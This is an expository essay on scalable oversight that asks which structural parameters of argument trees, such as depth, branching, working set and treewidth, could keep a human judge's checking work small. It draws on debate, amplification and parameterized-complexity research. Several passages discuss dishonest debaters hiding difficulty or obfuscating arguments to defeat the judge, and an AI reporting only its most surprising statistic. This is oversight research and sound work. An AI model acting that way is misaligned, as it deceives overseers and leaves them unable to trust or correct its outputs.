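# Which structural parameters of AI oversight tasks could plausibly stay small

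## What it means for checking to depend on a small parameter

Scalable oversight is AI safety research on how people can supervise AI systems whose work is too large or too difficult for one person to check. The judge is whoever decides, with limited time and expertise, whether to accept an AI's output. In some schemes, the judge is a weaker, trusted AI model. A judge can settle only a few simple claims, but the output may rest on thousands.

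*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) opens with a language model that drafts a legal contract. Every passage has to be right, because misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, and only people can judge whether a passage is right. Paying experts to read the whole contract for every piece of training feedback would be far too expensive. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) starts from a research project in quantitative social science, which is hard to check because many small decisions lie behind the result. An AI might compute hundreds of subgroup statistics and report only the most surprising one, and the finished paper might not show that it did so.

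In both cases the judge has to draw a conclusion about the whole from looking at a part. Whether that is reasonable depends on how the claims in the supporting argument are connected. A structural parameter is a number that describes those connections, such as how many levels of supporting claims the argument has or how many earlier claims each step uses, rather than the argument's total size. If such a number stays small while the argument grows, checking may still take little work.

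### Dividing the work

Factored cognition means splitting a hard question into many small, mostly independent questions, having different people or models answer them separately, and combining the answers. The non-profit Ought made this idea its research programme. Its *Factored Cognition* describes a thought experiment in which a person has fifteen minutes for a task and 100 equally able assistants with fifteen minutes each. Then every assistant gets 100 assistants too. Nobody has to understand the whole task. Whether hard problems can be solved this way is an open question. A 2023 course summary, *AGISF Week 4*, offers as a counterexample the 1999 online chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat a large crowd of coordinated amateurs. A modest experiment by Ought (2020), in which each participant judged one step of an argument, gives some evidence in favour. The evaluations separated true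 from false main claims no better than chance when there were no supporting claims, but did better with one or two levels of support. Ought presented the analysis as exploratory.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) adds an opponent. It proposes a game in which two AIs answer the same question, then take turns making short statements to win a judge's verdict. In an example about where to go on holiday, Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes two weeks. The debaters follow one line through the tree of possible arguments instead of listing everything relevant to the two destinations. The verdict on that line stands in for the whole tree, provided both sides chose their moves well. The scheme depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and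 colleagues treat as an empirical matter that may vary from one setting to another.

To prove anything about such schemes, theorists need a mathematical stand-in for the judge. They use an oracle, a function that takes one short question and returns 1 for yes or 0 for no. The oracle is a black box: anyone may ask it questions, but nobody can look inside to see how it reaches its answers. In the model of Brown-Cohen and colleagues the debaters consult the oracle too, but those consultations take up no human time, because a trained model predicts what a person would say. Only the judge's own questions go to a real person. Machine computation is therefore one budget and human answers are another, much tighter one. (A finer accounting, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, counts the bits of the debate transcript that the judge reads.)

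Complexity theory has results by which a weak checker can verify the work of a far more powerful machine, but they fail if the judge is treated as a black box and the work includes questions to it. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain why in *How to Avoid Debate*. If the output depends on every answer the judge gives, a checker who faces a single AI has to verify every answer. They add that people make mistakes, so an output that would flip if a few human answers changed does not mean very much.

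### Fixed-parameter tractability

Computer scientists usually count an algorithm as efficient if its running time grows like a fixed power of the input size n, such as n or n². The best known algorithms for many problems take exponential time. Parameterized complexity, the field that Rod Downey and Michael Fellows founded, is the study of which feature of the input causes this exponential growth. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable for a parameter k if some algorithm solves it in time f(k) · n^c, where c is a constant and f depends only on k. The function f may grow very fast, but the exponent of n does not depend on k.

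The standard example is vertex cover, the problem of choosing k of the n points in a network so that every link has at least one chosen end. Trying every set of k points takes roughly n^k steps. A faster method picks any link that has no chosen end yet. One of its two ends must be in the solution, so the method tries each in turn. Each try uses up one of the k choices, so the search is at most k levels deep and has at most 2^k branches. If the work on each branch is kept proportional to n, the total is about 2^k · n steps.

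This method fails on a slightly different problem, dominating set, in which every point must be chosen or have a chosen neighbour. An uncovered point may have hundreds of neighbours, any of which could cover it, so the search no longer splits in two. Theorists have strong evidence that no algorithm solves dominating set in time f(k) · n^c with k as the parameter.

van Rooij (2003), in *Tractable Cognition*, a dissertation that brought these ideas into psychology, compares the two kinds of growth at 10,000 steps per second. For n = 1,000 the figures are as follows, with the row for k = 5 worked out at the same speed:

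| k | 2^k · n steps | Time | n^k steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32,000 | 3.2 seconds | 10^15 | about 3,200 years |
| 10 | about 1 million | 1.7 minutes | 10^30 | 3.2 × 10^18 years |
| 20 | about 1 billion | 29 hours | 10^60 | 3.2 × 10^48 years |

A modern computer is much faster and would finish the 29-hour job in seconds. It would still get nowhere with 10^60 steps.

People are much slower. At one judgment a minute, even the 32,000 steps in the first row would fill about 67 eight-hour days. Oversight therefore needs something stricter than fixed-parameter tractability. The machines may take f(k) · n^c steps, but the number of human judgments should depend only, or almost only, on k. In the contract example, Brown-Cohen and colleagues want a person to read a small, fixed number of sentences, however long the contract is.

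### An argument of 1,024 steps

An argument such as a long calculation might have 1,024 steps, all of which must be right for the conclusion to hold. The main claim, that every step is correct, splits into two subclaims, one about steps 1 to 512 and one about steps 513 to 1,024. Each subclaim splits in half again, and after ten rounds of halving every claim concerns a single step, because 2^10 = 1,024.

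The result is an argument tree, in which a claim splits into subclaims, and these split again, down to leaf claims that the judge can settle directly. The branching number q is the number of subclaims each claim splits into, here 2. The decomposition depth d is the number of levels of splitting, here 10. In Li and colleagues' formal version, one question to the oracle settles each leaf, and a rule known to everyone turns the answers to the subclaims into an answer to the claim above them. In this example the rule is "all must be right". Such a tree has q^d leaves.

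Halving also works for arguments that look inherently sequential. Irving and colleagues suggest stating the conclusion of the first half and then choosing which half to discuss in detail. This requires the AI to write down what holds at the midpoint, step 512, briefly enough for the judge to understand.

A judge who visits every leaf still has to make 1,024 judgments, so the tree saves no work. If the judge errs on one step in a thousand, independently each time, the chance of getting through a flawless argument without a false alarm is only about 36%. If exactly one step is wrong and a second AI can identify it, that AI names the faulty half ten times in a row, and the judge checks only one leaf. If the second AI cannot locate the error and picks halves at random, it reaches the faulty step with probability 1 in 1,024. The tree has q = 2 and d = 10 in all three cases, but the judge's work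 ranges from one judgment to 1,024, so a depth of 10 does not by itself determine whether checking takes little work.

### Five tests for a candidate parameter

Many numbers describe the shape of an argument. To support an oversight guarantee, a parameter has to pass five tests.

1. **It has an exact definition.** Nobody can prove a theorem about how "clear" an argument is. Depth does have a definition, once it is settled what counts as a leaf. Even so, the value belongs to an argument and a judge together: an expert who can check eight steps at a glance needs only seven levels of halving where a novice needs ten.

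2. **A small value makes checking cheap.** This takes a theorem with f spelled out, and some parameters fail it outright. Niedermeier (2013), in *On Multivariate Algorithmics and Structure Detection*, gives the case of colouring a network so that linked points never share a colour, which is already NP-hard (as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check) with three colours. Keeping the number of colours small buys nothing. Depth has a subtler weakness. Visiting every leaf of a halving tree costs 2^d judgments, and an argument of a million steps has a depth of only 20, but 2^20 is a million again. The depth looks small because it is a logarithm.

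3. **Real outputs have small values.** No theorem can establish this. Even for vertex cover, the showpiece of the field, Niedermeier warns that in many applications k is not small and grows with the network. van Rooij makes the same division of labour: theory supplies f, and observation has to supply the range of k.

4. **The judge can confirm the value cheaply.** An AI's assurance that its argument has a small parameter is one more claim to check. For depth, the rules of the game can take care of it, since a debate that ends after ten rounds cannot go deeper than ten levels. A property spread over the whole argument is harder to confirm without reading the whole argument, unless an opposing AI can point to a violation.

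5. **It stays small when the AI itself chooses the argument.** A road network does not rearrange itself to defeat a route planner. An AI that training has rewarded for winning acceptance may well do the equivalent. According to *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a dishonest debater can split an easy problem into intractable subproblems, and this behaviour emerged naturally in earlier experiments. Worst-case theorems cover a hostile input at a given k, but they offer no protection against a hostile choice of k.

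A blunt remedy for a hostile choice is to set a limit and reject every argument that exceeds it. The protocol of Li and colleagues does this for sensitivity, which measures how easily a few wrong subclaims can overturn the claim above them. A debater who splits a claim into subclaims loses immediately if the split's sensitivity is over the limit. This rule shifts the burden to the honest AI, which needs an argument within the limit for every true conclusion it wants to defend.

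### The argument presented and the best argument available

A parameter's value for the argument the AI presents is easy to confuse with its minimum over all valid arguments for the same conclusion. If κ(A) is the value for argument A, then the minimum for a conclusion C is κ*(C) = min κ(A), where A ranges over every valid argument for C.

The two can differ widely, as the 1,024 steps show. Halving gives d = 10. Splitting the steps into 32 groups of 32 gives d = 2, with q = 32. Listing all the steps at once gives d = 1, with q = 1,024, and separating one step at a time gives d = 1,023, with q = 2. These are four presentations of the same argument, without any search for a shorter one. A limit on depth means little without a limit on branching, because any finite argument can have depth 1 if the judge will accept a long enough list.

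The parameter's value in the argument an AI presents determines how much work the judge has to do. Its minimum across all valid arguments for the same claim determines whether a limit is fair to an honest AI, and this is much harder to know. One argument with a small value is enough to show that the minimum is small, but showing that it is large requires ruling out every such argument, including those nobody has thought of. Measurements on real arguments therefore give only upper bounds on the minimum, since a compact proof may exist even when an AI produces a sprawling one.

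A suitable tree has to exist, and the debater also has to be able to use it. Li and colleagues prove that an honest debater with a correct answer always wins if such a tree exists and the debater can compute its splits and answer its subclaims within the time allowed. Their overview also describes a minimum amount of work for checking a claim, based on the claim's best decomposition, but the theorem only gives a minimum for checking one fixed, visible tree. It leaves open whether a different argument for the same conclusion would take less work to check.

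### How parameterized complexity chooses its parameters

Complexity theorists have looked for useful parameters in hard problems for decades, and Niedermeier calls the search an "art". The obvious candidate is the size of the solution, as in vertex cover. Other parameters describe the input, such as the largest number of links at any one point. Others measure a distance, such as how much error a solution may contain or how far the input is from an easy special case. The number of contested claims in a debate (claims that one debater asserts and the other disputes) resembles the distance from an easy case, because when no claims are contested, the judge has nothing to decide.

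Parameters can also be ranked against each other. Niedermeier calls k₁ stronger than k₂ if k₁ is at most a constant times k₂ on every input, while no constant works the other way round. A stronger parameter is small on more inputs, so a tractability result for it is more widely useful. Researchers who find a problem tractable for one parameter can therefore try a stronger one, or a weaker one if the problem is hard. *Towards fully multivariate algorithmics* calls for a race to find the smallest parameters that still give tractability. Niedermeier shows a chart of more than twenty parameters for a single problem about close-knit groups in networks. Some make the problem tractable, and for others it stays NP-hard even at constant values.

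Sometimes the natural parameter is large, but a smaller one can be used instead. For vertex cover, the natural parameter is the number of points in the solution. This number has an easily computed lower bound, and one algorithm has an exponential factor of 2.62^k′, where k′ is the excess over that bound. If the bound is 500 and the true answer is 506, the exponential factor is about 320 instead of 2^506.

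Niedermeier also recommends measuring every parameter one can think of on real data, and reports a case where an instance with a large parameter was easy to solve. A program had to cut a network of interacting proteins into dense clusters by deleting as few links as possible. The theorem gives a running time with a factor of 3^(4k), where k is the number of deletions. One network of 157 proteins took 108 deletions, which makes that factor larger than 10^200, yet the program finished in 0.06 seconds. When a parameter is large, the theorem no longer guarantees a practical running time, but the instance may still be easy. Losing that guarantee is serious for oversight, because good performance on ordinary data is weak evidence about inputs that an AI has picked to get past the check.

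van Rooij applied the same ideas to the human mind. Many cognitive scientists had assumed that people can compute only functions with polynomial-time algorithms, and some rejected theories of reasoning on that ground. van Rooij proposed a looser condition, the FPT-Cognition thesis: the functions that minds compute have parameters that are small in practice, and are fixed-parameter tractable for those parameters. Coherence reasoning, in which a person decides which beliefs to accept so that they fit together as well as possible, is NP-hard in general. It becomes fixed-parameter tractable when the parameter is the number of conflicts between pairs of beliefs. A later review, *Tractability and the computational mind*, describes several cases in which the polynomial-time thesis fails and the fixed-parameter version helps.

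The thesis does not define "small", as van Rooij acknowledges. Some restriction on the parameter's size is necessary, because every problem in NP is trivially fixed-parameter tractable if the parameter is the size of the whole input. If the thesis is right, the reasoning people manage unaided already has some small parameter, which is a reason to look for small parameters in arguments people write for one another. The thesis gives much less reason to expect them in arguments an AI has produced without needing a human to follow them.

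## How deeply a question must be decomposed

The decomposition depth of the 1,024-step argument was easy to count because every branch of its halving tree had the same length. In general, a leaf claim has depth 0, and any other claim has a depth one greater than its deepest subclaim. The depth d of an argument tree is the depth of its main claim. Only the longest path counts, so a tree with one branch of ten levels has depth 10 even if all the other branches stop after one.

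A shallow tree can still be large. With ten subclaims per claim, six levels are enough for a million leaves. Depth alone also doesn't determine how long the work takes. If the subclaims are independent and each has its own helper, a million leaves take little longer than six rounds of work, but a single helper has to get through all million in turn.

Depth also differs from the length of an AI's own reasoning, since a model may write ten thousand words about one subquestion that is never split further. *Exploring Depth Generalization in Large Language Models for Solving Recursive Logic Tasks* (He, 2026) trained small language models to evaluate nested true-or-false expressions, then tested them on longer and more deeply nested ones. On expressions with ten operators, accuracy fell from 80% at four levels of nesting to 51% at seven, no better than guessing. On average, accuracy correlated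 at −0.92 with depth and −0.21 with length. The paper's explanation is that each layer of the network can resolve about one level of nesting, while operations on the same level run in parallel. These models answered in a single pass, so the result may not apply to models that write out intermediate steps.

### Iterated amplification

A tree with a million leaves needs a million answers for a single question. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed iterated amplification as a way to get the benefit of such a tree without building it. A human expert splits a question into subquestions, copies of the current model answer them, and the expert combines their answers into one. The model is then trained to give that combined answer directly.

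At first the model answers at random, so the expert can deal only with questions that need no help, and the model learns those. The expert can then rely on the model for easy questions and answer ones that lie a level deeper, which the model learns in turn. If every imitation were perfect, then after d rounds a single call to the model would give the answer of a tree of depth d. (In practice the training runs continuously, and a second model learns to imitate the expert's splitting and combining, so that people handle only a sample of the questions.)

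If every question splits in two and the depth is 99, the full tree has 2^100 − 1 nodes, or about 10^30. A computer that handled a billion nodes a second would need about 40 trillion years to evaluate it. With perfect imitation, amplification would reproduce the tree's answer after roughly a hundred rounds, because each round adds one level on top of a model that already reproduces the levels below. A small depth therefore keeps the number of training rounds small, but the answer can still represent a huge amount of reasoning. A judge cannot inspect that reasoning afterward, because amplification never writes out the full tree.

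Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five algorithmic tasks, with a hand-written program in place of the human expert. In one task, the model had to find where an item ends up after up to 63 applications of the same reshuffling. The program halved the number of applications each time, so the hardest questions needed five halvings. The depth of the full tree grows only with the logarithm of the number of applications, but running the tree would take time proportional to the number itself, because the second half cannot start until the first has returned its result. Training avoided running the full tree by splitting each question only one level deep and having the model answer the subquestions directly.

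The model learned these tasks almost as fast as one trained on correct answers. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 example decompositions per task, whereas ordinary training used tens of millions of correct answers. Accuracy fell slightly with each extra level, because a right answer at one level depends on several right answers from the level below.

Christiano and colleagues say that these experiments provide no evidence on whether people can decompose interesting real tasks. Their argument that people can do so rests on a worked example, a comparison of two designs for a public transit system. The comparison splits into usefulness, cost and risks, and each of these splits further. The written-out part stops after three or four levels, at questions such as how common delays will be, which would still take some research to answer. Amplification only needs a split that helps the expert and several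 copies of the model do better than one copy alone, even if the split is inefficient.

### Why depth might stay small

Depth can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the number of steps. A task with a trillion steps needs 40 levels if each claim is split into halves, and 12 if each is split into ten subclaims. If depth always grew this slowly, no task that anyone could finish would need as many as 100 levels.

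Halving a task requires a short statement of what holds at the midpoint, and not all tasks have one. For a running total, the statement is a single number, but for a simulation of a million interacting parts, it is the state of every part, which is more than a judge can read.

A debater could avoid this by making claims about single parts, such as "part 7 has the value 3 at step 512". Checking that claim means asking about part 7 and its neighbours at step 511, then at step 510, and so on back to the start. Each claim is short, but the tree now has 512 levels instead of nine or ten, so its depth is no longer logarithmic in the number of steps.

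### When depth has to grow

A theorem from 2026 describes this trade-off. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, study a language model that can call itself on a subtask. The call opens a fresh context (the text the model can see at once), and only the answer returns to the context that made the call. The theorem fixes the largest context at size S, at least as large as the input, and compares what different arrangements can solve:

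| Arrangement | What it can solve with contexts of size about S | If S is polynomial in the input size |
|---|---|---|
| One context that only grows | Problems that take between about S and S² steps | P |
| One context with the best possible summarizing | Problems that need memory S, however long they take | PSPACE |
| Nested calls to a constant depth | The same | PSPACE |
| Nested calls to unlimited depth | Problems that take up to 2^O(S) steps | EXPTIME |

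PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and EXPTIME is the class it can solve in exponential time. Complexity theorists widely believe that EXPTIME is larger. Shallow recursion is therefore more powerful than an ordinary chain of thought, in which the text only grows, but no more powerful than a single context in which the model periodically summarizes its work and deletes the rest.

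The reason is that a computer working through a tree one branch at a time has to store only the contexts on its current path. A tree of depth D with contexts of size S therefore needs about D × S memory. If the depth is constant, a single context of about a constant multiple of S could do the same work. If EXPTIME is larger than PSPACE, it also follows that some problems have no tree with both polynomial depth and contexts of polynomial size.

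With unlimited depth, the decomposition works much like the simulation above. Each call determines the contents of one memory cell at one time step by making calls about the previous step. Writing down the cell and the step takes few symbols even when the number of steps is exponential, but the recursion may then be exponentially deep. Evan Hubinger had used this construction in his 2020 post *Weak HCH accesses EXP* to show that an idealized form of amplification reaches exponential time. The post also places debate in PSPACE.

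These are worst-case results, and nobody has shown that a contract or a research project is as hard as the hardest problem in EXPTIME. A constant depth in the theorem also does not limit the number of calls, so even a shallow tree can be enormous. The condition on the midpoint does carry over to oversight. A research project can be split in the middle if each stage ends in a short, checkable result, but a program in which every part can change every other part may not split this way.

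Yang and colleagues also tested recursion on Go positions on a 4 × 4 board, where a small model had to reproduce the full search that shows who wins. The recursive version got the whole search right in 91.8% of cases, compared with 73.4% for a chain of thought. It needed at most 54 tokens (word fragments) at once, while the chain of thought needed up to 16,356. On searches longer than those in training, the recursive version's score fell to 38.5% and the chain of thought's to 1.0%.

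The chain of thought gave the right winner 96.9% of the time but supported it with a valid search only 81.6% of the time. This is the more worrying result for a judge, because a judge who checked only the answer would have accepted faulty reasoning in roughly one case in seven.

### Errors over many steps

Even if a suitable tree exists, a person or an AI still has to get its steps right. If each step goes wrong independently with probability e, all N steps succeed with probability (1 − e)^N. For the 1,024-step argument, this is 36% at an error rate of 1 in 1,000, 90% at 1 in 10,000, and 0.003% at 1 in 100. Arranging the same steps in a shallower tree does not help, because N stays the same. Following a single path helps because fewer steps can go wrong. A debate on the halving tree involves only ten choices and one judgment, and at an error rate of 1 in 1,000 all eleven are right about 99%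 of the time.

Another remedy is to repeat each step and take a vote. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 moves, a little over a million. Leading models working alone had managed five or six disks before their success rate collapsed.

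The system gave every move to a separate call of gpt-4.1-mini, a small and fairly cheap model. Each call received the overall strategy, the current position and the previous move, and had to return the next move and the resulting position. The system repeated the call until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. It also discarded badly formatted answers and any longer than 750 tokens, because the error rate was around 1 in 1,000 for short answers but about 1 in 10 for those longer than roughly 700 tokens.

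The system made every move correctly. To see why voting helps so much, suppose that each vote is right with probability p and that all wrong votes agree on the same alternative. Waiting for a lead of k votes then gives the right answer with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

Raising this to the power N gives the chance of getting all N steps right. For 1,024 steps the results are:

| Error rate per vote | No voting | Lead of 3 votes | Lead of 5 votes |
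|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 36% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 1% | 0.003% | 99.9% | over 99.99% |
| 10% | practically 0 | 25% | 98% |

The lead required grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, N, so the total number of votes grows like N · ln N. Machines can cast these votes with little compute, but it is still more work than checking every step once. If people cast the votes in the 1,024-step example, a lead of three would take at least 3,072 judgments, or about 51 hours at one a minute.

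The million-move task was also unusually convenient. The prompt supplied the strategy, the researchers had decided in advance what counted as a step, and every step had one right answer that a program could match exactly. The decomposition tree was flat, with one level of splitting and a million leaves, so the experiment is no evidence that models can find a good decomposition themselves. Meyerson and colleagues report some promising early trials on multiplication but otherwise leave that problem to future work.

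### Steps that most voters get wrong

The formula also assumes that errors are independent. This was nearly true in the Hanoi experiment. When the researchers ran the model twice on 10,000 random steps, it got no step wrong both times. Even so, one move in the full run took 18 rounds of voting.

Step-by-step voting works less well on some other tasks. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) applied the same kind of voting to Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of n pieces swap places by sliding and jumping. The puzzle takes 168 moves for n = 12, far fewer than the Hanoi task. The models handled most moves easily, but their error rate rose above one half on a few hard ones.

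When more than half of the votes go to the same wrong answer, voting makes errors more likely. If 60% of votes go to that answer, requiring a lead of three votes gives the right answer 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of five gives it only 12% of the time. In the experiment, voting raised the success rate of OpenAI's o4-mini from 14% to 76% at n = 11, but only from 0% to 16% at n = 12.

Pushkin and Abbé got further by splitting the task less finely. When the votes on a move disagreed, the model predicted the next eight moves from nearby positions, and the system compared the overlapping predictions. The extra context sometimes exposed a mistake that could not be seen from a single position. With this method, o4-mini solved the task in 56% of runs at n = 12 and 76% at n = 13. The smallest pieces are therefore not always the easiest to get right, because isolating a step can remove the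 information that would reveal an error.

The hard moves differed between models, so a mixed group of voters might have done better. If most human judges share a misconception about a claim, the same arithmetic means that asking more of them makes the wrong verdict more likely.

### Recursive language models

Early language models lost accuracy quickly as depth increased. When EleutherAI, an open research group, gave GPT-3 nested arithmetic to solve step by step, its accuracy was 66% at depth 1, 39% at depth 2 and 17% at depth 3. Without written steps, its accuracy was 15%, 4% and 2%. These numbers are now only of historical interest, and more recent tests use whole documents instead of arithmetic.

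*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a method that keeps a long input outside the model, as a variable in a programming environment. The model writes code to look at parts of the input and can call a language model on any piece. At depth 0, it can run code but can't call other models. At depth 1, it can call ordinary models, and from depth 2 on, it can call models that can make further calls. The main comparisons with other methods use depth 1.

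The method helps most on OOLONG, a test in which the answer depends on nearly every line of a long text, and on a harder version, OOLONG-Pairs, in which it depends on nearly every pair of lines. In the table, the last two rows come from a reproduction by Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, and the others from Zhang and colleagues:

| Model and test | Model alone | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
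|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, OOLONG | 44.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5, OOLONG-Pairs | 0.1 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG | 36.0 | 48.0 | 26.0 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG-Pairs | 0.1 | 23.1 | 19.0 | 21.1 |
| DeepSeek v3.2, OOLONG | 0.0 | 42.1 | 33.7 | not tested |
| Kimi K2, OOLONG | 86.6 | 60.0 | 55.0 | not tested |

Depth 1 helped every model except Kimi K2, which was already good at the task. Deeper levels helped GPT-5 and mostly hurt the others. Zhang and colleagues attribute Qwen3-Coder's losses to syntax errors in its code, which spread when the calls below it also have to write code.

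Wang also found that the model became much slower with depth. On a simple search for one phrase in a long text, DeepSeek took 3.6 seconds alone, 89.3 seconds at depth 1 and 344.5 seconds at depth 2, while its accuracy fell from 100% to 85% and then 70%. In one run at depth 2, the model was supposed to find "magic numbers" hidden in the text but listed the magic numbers of nuclear physics instead.

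The reproduction used a single run of only 20 questions per condition, so the drop from 42.1 to 33.7 amounts to fewer than two questions. DeepSeek's score of zero on its own is also misleading, because Wang noticed that the model had found the answers but hadn't put them in the required format. The slowdown, however, is much too large to be due to sampling error.

Recursion may not be the main source of the gains either. GPT-5 scored 43.9 on OOLONG-Pairs at depth 0, where it could run code but not make recursive calls. *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (2026) reports a similar pattern for Qwen3-Coder on questions about computer code, where the model scored 20 alone, 53.8 with the programming environment and 59.8 with recursive calls added. In Zhang and colleagues' current results for the same model and benchmark, adding the calls lowers the score from 66.0 to 56.0.

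Depth does less harm when something catches errors before they move up the tree. *Hilbert* (2025) describes a system that splits mathematical theorems into smaller goals and writes proofs that a computer can check. Its success rate on a standard set of problems kept rising with depth, to 98.4% at depth 2 and 98.7% at depth 3, though by then it had little room left to improve. (How deep formal proofs themselves run is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

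All these experiments vary the depth that a system may use. None of them measures the depth that a question needs.

### Depth and the five tests

Depth is exactly defined once the rules fix the branching number and what counts as a leaf. A fixed number of debate rounds limits the depth, and the judge can confirm that the limit is met. The rules must also limit the length of claims, or an AI can make its argument shallower by packing more into each claim.

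Whether checking takes little work at a small depth depends on how reliably the opponent can find the faulty branch, as in the 1,024-step example. If the opponent can't do so reliably, the work can still grow exponentially with the depth d, for instance as ρ^d, where ρ is the sensitivity.

Whether real outputs have shallow trees is still an open question. There is good reason to expect them where a short claim can capture the state of the work at every midpoint, because depth then grows only logarithmically. The theorem gives a reason to doubt it elsewhere. The clearest successes provide little evidence on this question, because researchers supplied the decomposition in both the amplification experiments and the million-move puzzle.

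A limit on depth also applies to a dishonest AI, but that AI can still hide the difficulty in a leaf that only looks simple. The limit may hurt an honest AI more, because it may be unable to defend a correct answer if its work has no midpoint that can be stated as a short claim.

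## How many earlier claims each step depends on

The length of a midpoint statement depends on how many results the second half of an argument uses from the first half. A dependency graph shows these connections, with a point for every claim and a link from each claim to each earlier claim its justification cites. Three numbers measure how entangled such a graph is.

The premise count is the largest number of earlier claims that any one step cites.

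The working set is the largest number of earlier claims that a reader has to keep in view at once, if they read the claims in the order that keeps this number lowest. The order must put every premise before the steps that use it, and the reader can forget a claim once no later step needs it. From here on, dependency width means the working set.

Treewidth measures how close the graph is to a tree, ignoring the direction of the links. Its definition groups the claims into overlapping sets, called bags, and joins the bags into a tree. Every claim must appear in some bag, any two linked claims must share a bag, and the bags containing a given claim must form one connected piece of the tree. The width of such an arrangement is the size of its largest bag minus one, and the treewidth is the smallest width of any arrangement. Subtracting one gives an ordinary tree the value 1. A closed loop has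 treewidth 2, and ten claims with a link between every pair have treewidth 9.

### Four arguments compared

| Argument | Premise count | Working set | Treewidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of 1,024 steps | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Halving tree with 1,024 leaves | 2 | 11 | 1 |
| Grid of 32 × 32 claims | 2 | 32 | 32 |
| Chain in which every step also cites one definition | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In the chain, each step uses only the step before it, so the reader can forget everything else. In the tree, a reader who finishes one branch before starting the next has to remember at most one finished result at each of the ten levels, plus the leaf just read. Reading all the leaves first would mean remembering 1,024 claims.

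Each claim in the grid uses at most two others, the one above it and the one to its left. A reader going row by row still needs to keep a full row of claims available, and no other order requires fewer, so a small premise count doesn't guarantee a small working set. The simulation of many interacting parts has a similar graph, with the parts along one side and the time steps along the other.

In the last example, more than a thousand steps cite the same definition, but it takes up only one place in the reader's memory. Citing a claim many times therefore doesn't by itself increase how much the reader has to remember.

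The working set is at least as large as the premise count, because a reader needs all of a step's premises in view to check it. It is also at least as large as the treewidth, because the claims still needed at each moment, together with the next claim, form a bag of a tree decomposition, and these bags form a line. Theorems about small treewidth therefore cover every argument with a small working set. But an argument with small treewidth can have a large working set. For example, a conclusion that cites 1,000 unrelated premises has treewidth 1 and a working set of 1,000.

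### Why few connections make checking easier

If two parts of an argument share only a few claims, then once those claims are judged, nothing else in one part can affect the other.

Algorithms use this by working through the tree of bags from the leaves up. For each bag, they list every combination of true and false for its claims and keep those that are consistent with everything below. A bag of k + 1 claims has 2^(k+1) combinations, so the total work is about 2^(k+1) · n for many problems. Each bag has eight combinations at treewidth 2, compared with 2^33, or about 8.6 billion, for the grid.

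A machine does this work, and the number of bags still grows with the length of the argument. A person who reads a narrow argument from start to finish also has to judge every step. Small width saves human effort only when an opponent helps locate the error, as in the debate on the halving tree. At each midpoint, one AI states the claims that later steps still need. The other AI either disputes one of them, which places the error in the first half, or accepts them all, which places it in the second. With a working set of 5, the first AI makes at most 50 statements in ten rounds, and the judge checks one step. On the grid, the first AI might need 320 statements.

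### Argumentation graphs

Phan Minh Dung introduced argumentation frameworks in 1995. A framework is a graph whose points are arguments and whose arrows show which argument attacks which. A set of arguments is stable if no member attacks any member and the set attacks every argument outside it. Deciding whether some stable set contains a given argument is NP-hard in general but fixed-parameter tractable for treewidth. The algorithm labels each argument in a bag "in" or "defeated" and rejects any labelling in which one "in" argument attacks another. Before it drops a defeated argument from the bag, it checks that some "in" argument attacks it.

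*Tractable Abstract Argumentation via Backdoor-Treewidth* (Dvořák, Hecher and colleagues, 2022) extends this method to graphs with large but easy parts. A part is easy if its attacks never form a cycle, because each argument can then be accepted if all its attackers are rejected, and rejected if any attacker is accepted. A backdoor is a set of arguments whose removal leaves only easy parts. Each backdoor gives a new graph, formed by removing the easy parts and linking any two backdoor arguments that touched the same part. The backdoor-treewidth is the lowest treewidth among these graphs, and the smallest backdoor may not be the one that gives it.

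The motivating example is a negotiation over several subtopics. Each subtopic is easy to settle alone, but a further discussion connects them, because accepting one argument in the first subtopic means accepting another in the second. Only the claims in this connecting discussion count toward the width.

In a small formal example, a dense but acyclic cluster of four arguments connects to a star of four more, three of which attack themselves. The treewidth is 3 and the smallest backdoor has three arguments, but the backdoor-treewidth is 1. Adding arguments to the cluster raises the treewidth without limit, and adding self-attacking arguments to the star likewise raises the size of the smallest backdoor, but the backdoor-treewidth stays at 1. The backdoor-treewidth never exceeds the treewidth and is always below the size of the smallest backdoor.

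In tests on 1,134 graphs, the backdoor-treewidth was smaller than the treewidth for 611 and at most half of it for 519. The researchers also gave two versions of their solver 20 minutes per graph to count the stable sets:

| Graphs (378 of each kind) | Solved using treewidth | Solved using backdoor-treewidth |
|---|---|---|
| Combined from competition problems | 378 | 279 |
| Combined from generated problems | 184 | 377 |
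| Combined from both | 300 | 252 |

The new method did better only on the generated problems, which were designed to cover extreme values. Ordinary treewidth did better on the others, partly because finding the best backdoor is NP-complete and the solver has to rely on rough methods. The definition of "easy" also matters. If it means that every attack is mutual, the problem stays NP-hard even at a backdoor-treewidth of 0.

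In oversight, the easy parts might be calculations that a trusted program can check. The relevant width would then be that of the claims that still need human judgment.

### Dependencies missing from the graph

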